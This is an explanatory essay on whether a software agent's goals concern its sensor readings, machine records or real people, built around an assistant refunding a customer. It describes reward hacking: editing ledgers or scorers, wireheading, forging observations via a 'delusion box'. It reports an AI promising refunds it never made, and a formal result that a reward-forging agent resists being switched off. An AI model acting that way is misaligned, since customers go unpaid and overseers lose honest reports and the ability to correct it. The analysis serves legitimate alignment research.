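# What a software agent's goals refer to: machine state, people and the outside world

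## What a software agent can sense and change

A software agent is a program that chooses actions toward a goal and has only digital inputs and outputs. It reads files, web pages, messages and output from other programs, and it acts by writing files and sending requests. Many current software agents are computer-use agents, which operate a computer through a shell (a text window for commands), a browser or a graphical screen. They usually consist of a language model with some software around it. People ask such agents to book a flight or settle a customer's complaint, but the flight and the customer are outside the computer, and the agent has no direct contact with either.

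Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in the section *Agents Situated in Environments*, defines an agent as something that receives stimuli from its environment and has goals or "preferences over states of the world". The stimuli and the preferences can concern different things. The book's simplest example is a thermostat, which has an embedded preference for keeping a room's occupants at a pleasant temperature but senses only the temperature at its thermometer. The air next to the thermometer is the signal's proximal target, the nearby thing it directly indicates, and the occupants' comfort is its distal target, the more distant thing it is evidence for. A thermostat can do so little that nobody needs to decide which of the two its goal is about, but the question matters for an agent that can edit files and move money.

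### The machine underneath

An operating system, such as Windows or Linux, is the software that lets many programs share one computer. A process is a running program. Processes cannot directly access the disk or each other's memory, so the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, handles that access for them. In an example from Harvard course notes, a process works with named files while the kernel deals with the disk.

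A process gets something from the kernel by making a system call. Course notes from Wellesley compare a system call to a request, which the kernel can refuse, and an ordinary function call to an "undeniable demand". Modern systems have a few hundred kinds of system call, according to *The OS Kernel and System Calls*, including ones that start or kill a process and ones that read, write or delete a file. A common reason for refusal is a file permission, a setting on each file that determines who may read, change or run it. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program accepts from another, often over a network, and the form of the replies.

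A language model by itself has none of this. It takes in text or images and produces text. In describing its shell tool, OpenAI writes that a model on its own "can only propose shell commands". A harness passes the model its inputs, runs its commands and records what it did. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a long text containing the available tools, the user's request, the current folder and a note on which folders the agent may write to. The model answers with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments (for example, the shell and a command that prints a file). The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the text, and sends the whole text to the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message instead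 of a tool call. That message, which in Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for", ends the loop. The basic loop contains no separate check that the file exists.

An agent that works through a graphical screen has the same arrangement, with screenshots as input and clicks and keystrokes as output. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, compare an agent's tools to system calls because an agent has no other way to cause effects such as a file write, a new process or a request to an outside service. The comparison also holds for input, since everything the model receives about the world is data that another program prepared. The agent's interface is the full set of these input and output channels. Any channel whose value the agent reads as evidence is a sensor, even if no physical device is involved.

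### World, reading and action

LaValle, Center and colleagues (2023), in *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering*, supply a compact notation. They had robots and animals in mind, and their agents have bodies, but the notation carries over to programs without trouble. Let *x* be the state of the world outside the agent, and *u* an action. The action leads to a new state, *x′ = f(x, u)*. The agent does not receive *x*. It receives a reading *y = h(x)*, where *h* is the sensor map. In nearly every interesting case *h* is many-to-one: different worlds produce the same reading. The set of worlds compatible with a reading is its preimage,

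*h⁻¹(y) = { x : h(x) = y }*.

An agent with memory can infer more about the world than it could from its latest reading alone. It can keep a set of possible worlds, work out how its action would change each one, and then rule out those that do not fit the new reading. If the agent assigns probabilities to the possible worlds, this procedure becomes Bayes' rule. However, no amount of memory or calculation can distinguish two worlds that would have produced the same readings all along.

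People who build tests for agents call this picture a "partially observable Markov decision process", a decision problem where the next state depends on the current state and action, and the agent has only partial evidence of the state. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) simulate a shop and an airline where an agent serves customers and can reach the company's database only through API calls. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes the hidden state of that test as a snapshot of the database and the user's situation. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026), which uses a successor of the test, the agent observes only user messages and tool results.

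### Ana's refund

Suppose an online shop owes Ana forty euros and tells an assistant to "make sure Ana gets her refund". The assistant has access to a payment company's API, the shop's support tickets and the shop's ledger. Its goal could be any of five things.

| Link in the chain | What the agent can read | What the agent can write |
|---|---|---|
| The API replied "success" | The reply | The request, and perhaps the log that keeps the reply |
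| The ticket says "resolved" | The status field | The status field |
| The ledger has a row for the refund | The row, through a query | The row, if it has write permission |
| The bank confirms | A status or reference number that the payment company passes on | Nothing at the bank; it can only send further requests |
| Ana has the money | Nothing directly; at most a message from Ana | Nothing directly; it can ask her |

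If each link either holds or fails, there are 32 possible worlds. An assistant that reads only the first three links can get eight readings, each compatible with four worlds. After it reads "success", "resolved" and a row in the ledger, Ana has no money in two of the four remaining worlds. Rewriting the ticket or the ledger cannot reduce the number of possible worlds, but a reading from the bank would reduce it to two. The four worlds are far from equally likely. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, the payment company's guide for merchants, calls failed refunds rare, and an assistant that reads three good signs and concludes that Ana will be paid will usually be right. The exceptions arise in quite ordinary circumstances.

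Web APIs attach a numeric code to each reply, and codes in the 200s indicate some kind of success. The HTTP standard (RFC Editor, 2022) describes code 202, "Accepted", as "intentionally noncommittal" because the server has taken the request but may never act on it. Code 201 means that the server has fulfilled the request and created something. A program that treats the two codes alike can't tell whether the server has fulfilled its refund request or only accepted it, and in either case the refund itself may not have begun.

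A closed ticket or a message to the customer is even weaker evidence, since an agent can produce either without making a payment. When Anthropic had an older version of its Claude model run a vending machine in its office, the model promised refunds that it never processed, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

A refund can be delayed or fail between the ledger and the bank. If the shop's Stripe balance is too low, Stripe keeps a card refund pending until the balance is sufficient. For bank transfers, Stripe's *Refund bank transfer payments* uses "succeeded" for a refund that "is expected to arrive in customer's bank". If Ana's account number has a typo, or her name does not match the bank's records, her bank sends the money back and the status changes from "succeeded" to "requires_action". If she never supplies correct details, the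 refund fails 45 days after it was created. The money from a failed card refund can take up to 30 days to come back.

The last link can also fail when a shop refunds a bank transfer to the customer's "cash balance", a credit that Ana can spend only on later purchases from the same shop. Stripe says this kind of refund succeeds immediately, so an assistant trying to get a "succeeded" status quickly would tend to choose it. An assistant can also miss a refund that Ana has received. When a shop refunds a card very soon after the purchase, the original charge may disappear from her statement, with no separate credit. An assistant that took the missing credit to mean she hadn't been refunded might pay her again by another route.

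*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues that a sender on a computer network needs to know whether the receiving computer acted on a message, which an acknowledgement of delivery doesn't show. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned such an acknowledgement for every message it delivered, but applications got little use out of it. For file transfers, the paper proposes that the receiving computer read the finished file back from its own disk, compute a checksum (a short number that would almost certainly differ if the file had changed) and return it for comparison. Programmers at M.I.T. had relied instead on checks at each hop of the network. One gateway machine began to swap a pair of bytes about once in every million while copying data internally, where none of those checks applied, and the errors corrupted the source files of an operating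 system.

For Ana's refund, the end-to-end check is a message from Ana saying that the money arrived. The message is still only a reading, because Ana might be looking at the wrong transaction or someone else might have written it. But it is much less likely than the agent's other readings to occur if the money hasn't arrived.

### Where a scorer stops

A scorer is the program or model that turns the record or end state of a run into a score. A reward is a score that an agent's training or its decisions aim to increase. Both have to stop at some link in the chain. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) separates the transcript, where an agent may write that it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. In its refund example, the scorer requires, among other things, a ticket with the status "resolved" and a refund with the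 status "processed". Checking these records is much better than trusting the agent's own message, but the check still stops at the third link.

In *τ-bench*, there are no real customers or goods behind the database. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle, and a language model plays her from a written instruction. The agent scores 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct end state and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64, the savings she asked about; otherwise it scores 0. Yao and colleagues grant that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent could issue the return without asking the customer to confirm. The telecom tasks in *τ²-Bench* (2025) check the state of the customer's simulated phone, and the agent earns its reward when the phone's mobile data works. A scorer can also fail an agent that serves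 the customer well. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during one of these tests, and so failed the task as written while getting the customer a better result.

### Three kinds of goal

The value of an observation-based goal depends only on the agent's sensor readings, *y*. For example, the goal "Get the API to return 'succeeded'" has the same value in every world that produces the same readings (the preimage of *y*), whether or not Ana has the money.

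With a state-based goal, the value depends on the actual contents of a specified system, such as whether the refunds table holds a row for Ana's order marked "processed". This is a function of one part of *x*. The assistant can be wrong about those contents if a query fails or returns an old copy, and forging the query's output would not achieve the goal. The goal can be met even if Ana has not received her forty euros.

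The value of a model-based goal depends on quantities in the agent's own model of the world, including ones it cannot observe. Whether Ana can spend the forty euros is one of these latent variables, which the agent must infer from its readings. Only a model-based goal reaches the end of the chain, and how well it does so depends on the model. If "succeeded" and "paid" are the same thing in the model, the assistant will behave as if it had the observation-based goal.

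The three goals lead to different behavior when the account number is mistyped. An assistant that only needed to see "succeeded" once is finished when that status appears. An assistant with the state-based goal, which is about the refunds table, has work to do again when the status changes back, provided the goal covers that later date. An assistant with the model-based goal has some reason to ask Ana before then, because a decent model assigns some probability to transfers bouncing. If the assistant can write to the table, editing the row completely fulfills the state-based goal but does nothing to fulfill the model-based one, as long as the model includes the fact that the assistant made the edit.

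### The comparison with robots

Like a software agent, a robot has only signals to work from, even though it has cameras and wheels. LaValle and colleagues describe a robot that works out its position from its distance to a landmark. If someone moves the landmark five metres, the robot's estimate is off by five metres, and it can't detect the error from its readings. They call this an illusion, meaning an internal state that is plausible under the agent's own model but does not correspond to the actual state. In another example, the robot judges distance by the strength of a radio signal. If a tower two units away doubles its power, the robot computes a distance of about 1.4 units.

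With three towers, though, almost any small change to one of them leaves the robot with three circles that don't all meet at one point, so it can tell that something is wrong. Cross-checking works for refunds too, if the sources are independent. A ledger that copies its rows from the payment API's replies is not a second independent source.

One real difference is that people can easily make exact copies of digital surroundings, which nobody can do with Ana's town. Every trial of a *τ-bench* task starts from the same database, and Yao and colleagues ran each of the shop tasks more than 40 times to check the wording. Stripe provides test bank accounts for which a refund always succeeds, and the status an assistant reads in such a test can be identical to the one it would read for a live payment.

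Another difference is that much of a software agent's evidence is in records that it may be able to change, often with the same tools it needs for its job. Its memory can be one of these records. Bolin explains that when a Codex session grows too long, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, and the model continues from that.

A software agent's sensors are themselves programs, and other programs can alter the data they receive. HTTP, for example, has a status code, 203, for replies that an intermediary program has altered. In the notation, part of *x* is the code *c* that computes the reading from the rest of the world *w*, so that *y = c(w)*. If an action replaces *c* with a program that always prints "succeeded", every world produces the same reading, and the preimage of that reading is the set of all worlds. A robot could also put tape over its camera, so the difference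 is partly one of degree. But a robot's ordinary movements seldom reach its lens, whereas a shell command that edits a report can also edit the script that checks the report, unless file permissions or a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) prevent it. Theorists call such an agent embedded because it is part of the environment it acts on.

Assistants with any of the three goals may act identically as long as every link in the chain holds, so a record of successful refunds will not distinguish them and other evidence is needed. Philosophers have argued over what makes a goal be about a person at all. Researchers use formal theory and thought experiments to work out what an agent with a given kind of goal would do if it could reach its own sensors or reward. Built systems, from the Unix softbots of the 1990s onward, show which goals engineers have managed to write down. Controlled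 experiments test agents in situations where links are deliberately broken, and engineering measurements establish what a sandbox keeps out of reach. Incident reports describe deployments and tests where links broke without anyone planning it, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens.

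## Philosophical arguments: when a goal is about a person and not a record

After the refund assistant reads "succeeded", "resolved" and a row in the ledger, some state inside it leads it to act as if Ana has her money. That state could be about the money or only about the three readings. If Ana's bank then sends the transfer back, the state was mistaken if it was about her money, but correct if it was only about the readings. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a state is about, and many of them hold that a state has content only if it can be wrong. On this view, smoke has no content even though it carries information about fire, because it can't be wrong about fire.

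### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could have meaning of their own. They mean something to programmers, but Harnad called that meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every definition leads to more characters. An assistant that looks up "refund" in a payment company's manual is not much better off, since the word is defined there using other words, such as "balance" and "transfer".

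Harnad's solution was to tie a basic set of symbols to the senses. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that he proposed iconic representations, which are analogue copies of what objects project onto a sensory surface, and categorical ones, which keep only the features needed to identify a kind of thing. Combinations of the basic symbols would then produce the rest of the language. In a 2007 paper with Scherzer, Harnad told researchers to "scale up to the robotic Turing test", which requires a machine to deal with objects as well as hold a conversation.

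The refund assistant fails that test. But a robot body would help less with a refund than with an apple, because a bank balance has no look or feel. A robot in Ana's kitchen could at least recognise Ana, but to find out about the money it would have to read her banking app, which is another record.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) object to Harnad's solution more generally. Tying a word to a sensory state connects two representations inside the same system, which leaves unexplained what connects the sensory state to the world. They imagine a brain implant that records everything a person senses and does from birth, and a neural network that learns from millions of such recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would closely tie the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick, but it would have learned only from recordings,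 just as a language model learns only from text.

They also deny that a system needs senses of its own. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can talk about it because they learned the word from others, in a chain that leads back to people who handled it. Looking back on the paper in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière count diagrams and instruments among these indirect routes. An assistant has such a route to Ana, because she typed her name into an order form, the shop stored the form, and a query later returned it.

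### Externalism, the vat and the virtual world

This reply depends on semantic externalism, the view that what a word or thought refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies this view to AI and holds that nobody could discover what "Paris" refers to by examining only the speaker, or only the computations in a neural network.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of a student called Luke. The only thing Luke has read about the mathematician Peano is a sentence that wrongly credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel proved this, so Luke's only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. But when Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, because he got the name through a chain of speakers that began with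 Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would refer to nobody, because no such chain connects them to Peano. By the same reasoning, an assistant could refer to Ana even if every field in her customer record were wrong.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point about substances. He imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. People there call it "water", and their word refers to XYZ even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. The payment company's test accounts, where no real money moves, are something like a Twin Earth for refunds. If two assistants had the same code but one had only ever dealt with test accounts, they might mean different things by "refund".

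In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam imagined a brain that has always been in a vat, wired to a computer that gives it the experiences of an ordinary life. No tree has ever helped cause this brain's thoughts, so when it thinks "there is a tree", it isn't thinking about trees. If the thought is about anything, it is about whatever in the computer produces the tree experiences. Putnam concluded that the brain could not think truly that it was in a vat, since its word "vat" would not refer to vats.

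David Chalmers starts from a similar point in *Reality+* (2022) but argues, more optimistically, that virtual objects are real objects made of data, with real effects. Someone who has lived in a simulation since birth and believes there is a tree in the garden is right, because "tree" has always referred to digital trees in that person's language.

An agent that had learned everything in a simulated shop would be right in the same way when it reported a refund. Its word "refund" would refer to a change in the shop's database, and its goal of refunding customers would be entirely about that database. This would become a problem if a company connected the agent to a real shop. The agent's concepts would never have been about Ana's money, and editing a database row could count as a refund by the agent's own standards. Virtual realism therefore vindicates the agent's beliefs but also gives a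 reason not to trust it with Ana's money.

LaValle and colleagues instead treat virtual reality as the engineering of illusions. That description suits a pilot in a flight simulator, who learned the word "runway" outside it. Agents built on language models are more like the pilot than like someone who has always lived in a simulation, because their models first learned the word "refund" from text by people who had waited for real refunds, and practiced in simulated shops afterwards.

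Mandelkern and Linzen offer an even closer human equivalent, Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that shows text and sends his replies. Unlike Putnam's brain, Izzy exchanges messages with people. If he learns to converse and writes a sentence about Peano, most readers will agree that he has referred to Peano.

### Whether language models' words refer

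Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's lack of senses is the wrong reason to doubt that its words refer, and that the real question is whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. Belonging may require intentions, but it can't require an intention to refer to whatever fits one's beliefs, since Luke would then be referring to Gödel. A weaker requirement is an implicit intention to use a name as others use it. Children meet this requirement and ants don't, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models do, so they don't claim to have shown that a model's words refer.

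*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that externalism about reference does not make the intention to refer unnecessary, because a speaker can intend to refer to Peano while knowing nothing about him. That seems correct, so both sides need to explain what a model can intend.

According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model detects patterns in how people describe the world, not in the world itself. Unlike a person, it cannot check whether the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" is true. This objection is weaker against a computer-use agent than against a model that only produces text, because the agent can send a request and observe what changes, although the change it observes is still in the payment company's record.

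Similarity in structure between a model's internal states and the world is not enough to show that the model represents the world, because someone with enough freedom in choosing the mapping can match almost any two sets of things. Some researchers still point to such similarities. Coelho Mollo and Millière review experiments in which researchers recovered the coordinates of cities from language models' internal states with better than chance accuracy, and with greater accuracy for larger models. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) agrees that a match alone is insufficient, but considers it possible that models trained on text represent the world and treats this as an empirical question.

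The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for a state to refer to something. The state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to the thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. A language model can meet the first condition through text written by people who interact with the world. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, in which people rate a model's answers and further training reinforces whatever produced the preferred ones. If raters prefer true answers, the model's success depends on how the world is. They argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough in a narrow domain. For example, a model that predicts legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board because doing so improves its predictions.

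*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, an abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, accepts this general approach but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that a model's states represent word co-occurrence statistics before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning shifts what they represent toward human beliefs, as people express them in text and ratings. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, similarly argues that a model's history of selection gets its connection to the world from the human raters.

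The critics' argument is more convincing in the case of Ana's refund. When the assistant tells Ana that her money is on its way, a rater reading the conversation can judge the tone and perhaps the log, but can't see her bank account. Training then reinforces whatever convinces the rater. A claim about the capital of France is different, because the rater can look it up. There may be no single answer for a whole model, since its states could be about the world where raters checked the facts and about raters' opinions elsewhere.

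### The frog, the fly and the retina

Philosophers of mind call a more general version of this difficulty the distality problem. When a fly passes a frog, light from the fly forms an image on the frog's retina, the image makes the optic nerve fire, and the resulting brain state triggers the tongue. The problem is to explain why the brain state means that there is a fly, and not that there is a fly-shaped image on the retina. Philosophers also dispute whether the frog represents the fly as a fly, as food or as something small, dark and moving, but Garson points out in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that everyone in that dispute already assumes that the brain state is about the insect.

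The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* begins with a "crude causal theory", on which a state represents whatever causes it. Flies cause the frog's state, but so do retinal images and pellets flicked past the frog. On this theory, all of these causes are part of the content, so the frog can never be wrong. Nobody holds the theory, but it shows that a better one must allow for error. Applied to the assistant, it makes the "refund done" state about anything that ever produces the right reply, including a software bug.

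Informational theories start from what a signal reliably indicates. Fred Dretske first held that a state indicates a condition only if, given the state and normal background circumstances, the probability of the condition is one. A ringing doorbell no longer indicates a visitor if squirrels learn to press it. Because indication in this sense leaves no room for error, Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He then found a problem with this proposal in certain ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that steer them toward magnetic north, and so down to sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. A person with a bar magnet can lead them upward, where they die. The magnets have failed if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but they have worked correctly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and nothing in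 the bacteria favors one description over the other.

Dretske argued that a mental state can be about an outside object, rather than a sensation, when an animal has several ways of detecting that object. Garson's example is a kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight or sound and can learn to use smell as well. Its "snake" state can't be about any one sensation, since others produce it equally well, or about a fixed list of sensations, since learning keeps adding to the list, so it must be about the snake. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so every animal has a final list. Garson replies that the mechanism's function is to respond to whichever signs the rat learns to use, not to a particular list. Others doubt that information alone can determine what a state is about. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián argue that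 newer informational theories still place content at the wrong distance from the animal.

Ruth Millikan looks instead at the systems that use a state. The frog's prey-catching system exists because, on enough past occasions, there was food where the frog snapped. The food nourished the frog and the retinal image didn't, so the state means that there is food there. Critics answer that the frog also needed the image to catch anything, so the image may belong among the conditions for success too. Karen Neander responds by asking which response was a means to the other. Evolution favored frogs that responded to the image because by doing so they responded to the insect, and the reverse isn't true. Neander adds that evolution can't select an animal for a sensitivity it never had. A frog's eyes can't detect nutrition, so in her view the frog sees something small, dark and moving.

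### What training selects

In a trained agent, most of the selection happens during training, which strengthens whatever led to reward. Suppose the assistant learned its job in a simulated shop where the scorer reads the refunds table. On Millikan's theory, its "refund done" state is about whatever had to be true on the occasions when using the state led to reward. That was a row in the table, since the simulation involved no money. The frog's state is about the fly because an image on the retina can't nourish the frog. But a row in a table can earn a reward, so the same reasoning makes the assistant's state about the row that the scorer reads. If the assistant could also earn the reward by changing the scorer, its state might be about the score instead. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne draw a closely related formal contrast between proximal and distal hypotheses about reward.

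Training on live refunds would not automatically help. Philosophers of biology distinguish the effects a trait was selected for from its side effects. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped animals survive. If the scorer checks the ledger before the money moves, the payment does not affect the reward, so it is a side effect like the thumping, even if it followed every time.

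Neander's rule gives the same result for another reason. A fly causes the image on the retina, but a ledger row comes before the payment it records, so reading the row can't be a means of responding to that payment. Ana's message saying that the money arrived and a bank's later confirmation are both effects of the payment. If Neander is right, developers who want the assistant's state to be about Ana's money have to let such evidence affect the reward.

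The many-routes answer looks more hopeful, since an assistant can learn to recognise a payment from a status code, a bank statement or a customer's thanks. Loewer's objection applies rather literally here, because developers often fix a model's weights when training ends, which closes the list of signs it has learned. Models can still pick up new signs from examples in their input, and Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as real learning, although its effects disappear afterwards. But many routes help only if they all track the payment itself, and if reward always followed the scorer's verdict, what they have in common may be that verdict.

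This doesn't prove that the assistant wants the score. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu. A mutation lets some color-blind kimu detect red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the state that seeing red produces in a kimu represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski finds that absurd, because a kimu would run happily toward a red flag in a crowd of snorf. If he is right, selection for one thing can produce a creature that wants another. Likewise, an assistant selected for its scores might instead care about customers, or about ending conversations politely. Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that what a model represents is "alien", tracking features that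 matter for reward but match no human concept.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) derives an AI system's functions from what people design, deploy or use it to do, without relying on its training history. A component's function comes from its contribution to that, even if nobody knows how the component works. On this view, the mineral structures that make Roman concrete last in seawater had a function, although the Romans knew nothing about them. Similarly, an assistant that a shop deploys to pay refunds has that function however it was trained, and it malfunctions if it edits the ledger instead. This is a good account of what the assistant is supposed to do. According to the abstract, the approach is also a better basis for predicting failures. That is less convincing in this case, because an assistant's behavior when the ledger and the bank disagree depends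 more on its training than on the shop's purposes.

### Referring to Ana and aiming at her refund

An agent can refer to Ana without having a goal that is about her, though discussions of grounding often treat these as one question. A clerk who earns a bonus for every closed ticket can know who Ana is, describe her complaint and lie to her about it, and still have a goal that is about tickets.

Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself does. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask about internal states and don't claim that a model understands anything. Even if both papers are right, it doesn't follow that an assistant instructed to refund Ana is trying to get her the money. The assistant must be able to represent Ana before it can have a model-based goal about her, but the same ability would also help it write her a convincing false confirmation.

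David Papineau deals with goals more directly, arguing that a desire is about the effect that past selection favored it for producing. He then explains beliefs through desires. The belief that sends a hungry person to the fridge is about food being there, because going there satisfies the hunger only if there is food. Applied to the assistant, the theory implies that the assistant's goal is about the row or the score. A standard objection is that new desires have no past selection to give them content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree while wearing carrots for horns, which probably nobody has wanted before. The usual reply is that a new desire gets its content from the concepts that make it up.

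"Refund Ana forty euros" is also new, since training almost certainly never included this Ana and this order. If the assistant's goal gets its content from the words of the instruction, it can be about Ana, because "refund" and "euro" have a history of human use much older than any scorer. If it gets its content from what training reinforced in similar situations, it is probably about the record. Much of the disagreement is over which of these determines the content, though an agent could have both an accurate representation of the instruction and habits that raise the score. The harness can also keep "Ana has her money" in a list of tasks while the model works toward "succeeded", and Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content in such a system belongs to the model or to the whole loop.

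### Names and account numbers

According to externalism, "Ana" can go on referring to Ana even when everything in her file is false. An account number, however, picks out whichever account the bank currently assigns to it, whatever the sender had in mind. Check digits catch most typing mistakes, but not a valid number copied from the wrong row. In that case, the assistant's sentence "I have sent Ana's refund" is about Ana, even though the payment goes to someone else.

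Saul Kripke's distinction between speaker's reference and semantic reference fits this case. Two people see Smith raking leaves in the distance, mistake him for Jones, and say that Jones is working hard. The speakers mean Smith, though the name still refers to Jones. Human listeners can often work out whom the speakers mean, but a payment system has only the number and perhaps a name to compare with it. A bank that checks the two against each other therefore helps Ana more than the assistant's correct understanding of who she is.

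Other identifiers can also lead to the wrong person. An email address can pass to a new owner, and a search for "Ana" can return another customer with the same name. Invented names carry a similar risk. Mei Davis is a simulated customer in *τ-bench*, but the same name in a live system could lead to a real person. In one test, a fictional target turned out to share its name with a real company. An agent could therefore act on a real person while talking about a fictional one. A goal about Ana needs both a concept of her and an identifier that leads to her, and the agent has to check that identifier against the world.

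### What argument alone can settle

Philosophical arguments can show that having only digital inputs does not by itself prevent an agent from referring to people, because the same reasoning would mean that Izzy could not refer to them either. They can also show that a good score does not establish what the agent's goal is. They are much less useful for working out what goal a particular agent has. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that comes into existence with no history. If the history of a thought determines what it is about, Swampman's thoughts are about nothing, although he behaves just like the original. Suppose that two training runs, one on live refunds and one in a simulator, ended with identical weights. Under a theory based on history, the two assistants could have different goals even though they would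 do the same thing in every situation, so the theory would not help a shop choose between them.

The shop needs a test like Pietroski's red flag, which puts something red where the snorf are. Philosophical arguments can explain why an assistant that investigates a doubtful "succeeded" would differ from one that closes the ticket, but the shop can only learn which kind it has by running a trial.

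## Formal theory: goals defined on observations, machine state or a model of the world

A trial shows what one assistant did in the cases the shop thought to stage. Formal theory defines an agent's goal and beliefs and derives from them what the agent would do in any case, including cases no shop would want to stage.

### AIXI

Most of this work starts from AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. At each step AIXI sends out an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which is just a number. It doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every program *q* that could be producing its inputs and gives each one a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A program that is ten bits shorter than another therefore counts 1,024 times as much. The weight of a whole sequence of inputs, up to some last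 step *m*, is the total weight of the programs that would produce it:

*w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))*, over all *q* with *U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ*

Here *U* is a universal computer that runs *q* on the agent's actions. Programs that past inputs have contradicted drop out of the sum. At step *k*, in the formula that Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give in *Embedded Agency*, AIXI chooses

*aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · w*

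Each Σ sums over the inputs that might arrive at one step, and each max picks the best action at that step, given the inputs received so far.

Nothing in the formula refers to Ana or to money. To use AIXI in the shop, someone would have to press a reward button whenever a customer got a refund. AIXI might pay refunds at first, but some of the programs it considers describe the button and the wire behind it. Once those programs had enough weight, AIXI would expect more reward from taking control of the wire than from any number of refunds. Researchers call this wireheading, after rats that neglected to eat because they could activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centers.

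AIXI is also not part of the world it acts on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but can't be altered by anything in the game. This separation is built into the mathematics, because AIXI considers only computable worlds and is itself uncomputable.

### The delusion box

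*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers agents modelled on AIXI that can change their own inputs. In its model, an inner environment produces an observation *oᵉ*, and a "delusion box" between that environment and the agent applies a function *d*, so the agent receives *o = d(oᵉ)*. Each action combines an ordinary action for the inner environment with a program for the box to run. The box initially passes observations through unchanged. For the refund assistant, the box would be the script that computes its status reading.

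The reinforcement-learning agent, of which AIXI is a special case, gets its utility from the reward in its observation, so it programs the box to replace that reward with 1, the maximum. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and *r̄* the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P·r̄ + (1 − P)*, which assumes the agent would get the full reward of 1 in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once *P* exceeds *1/(2 − r̄)*, if not sooner. This threshold is two thirds when *r̄* is 0.5 and about 0.91 when *r̄* is 0.9. Exploration can bring *P* as close to 1 as necessary, so a high *r̄* delays the switch but doesn't prevent it.

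The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 once, when its observations meet a fixed condition, and each step of delay halves that value. If it could forge the right observation with the box in one step or obtain it without the box in four, it would forge once it thought the box had more than a one in eight chance of working. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility from correct predictions, so it has the box produce a stream of observations that is easy to predict. Both agents must overwrite their observations and so can no longer observe the world, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite just its reward and still observe everything else.

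The knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility comes from ruling out hypotheses about its environment, is the only one that does not keep using the box, because it would learn very little from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI, but it would be poorly suited to paying a shop's refunds, since it might learn more from a failed payment than from a successful one.

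Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In one simple case, the reinforcement-learning agent can either stay as it is or become a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and always sets the box's output to zero. The agent's reward is 1 exactly as long as its code is intact, and its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. An agent that forges its own rewards therefore has a reason to act against anyone who might switch the forgery off, so it is not necessarily passive. They present most of these results as "arguments" rather than full proofs.

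### Doing the task or editing the record

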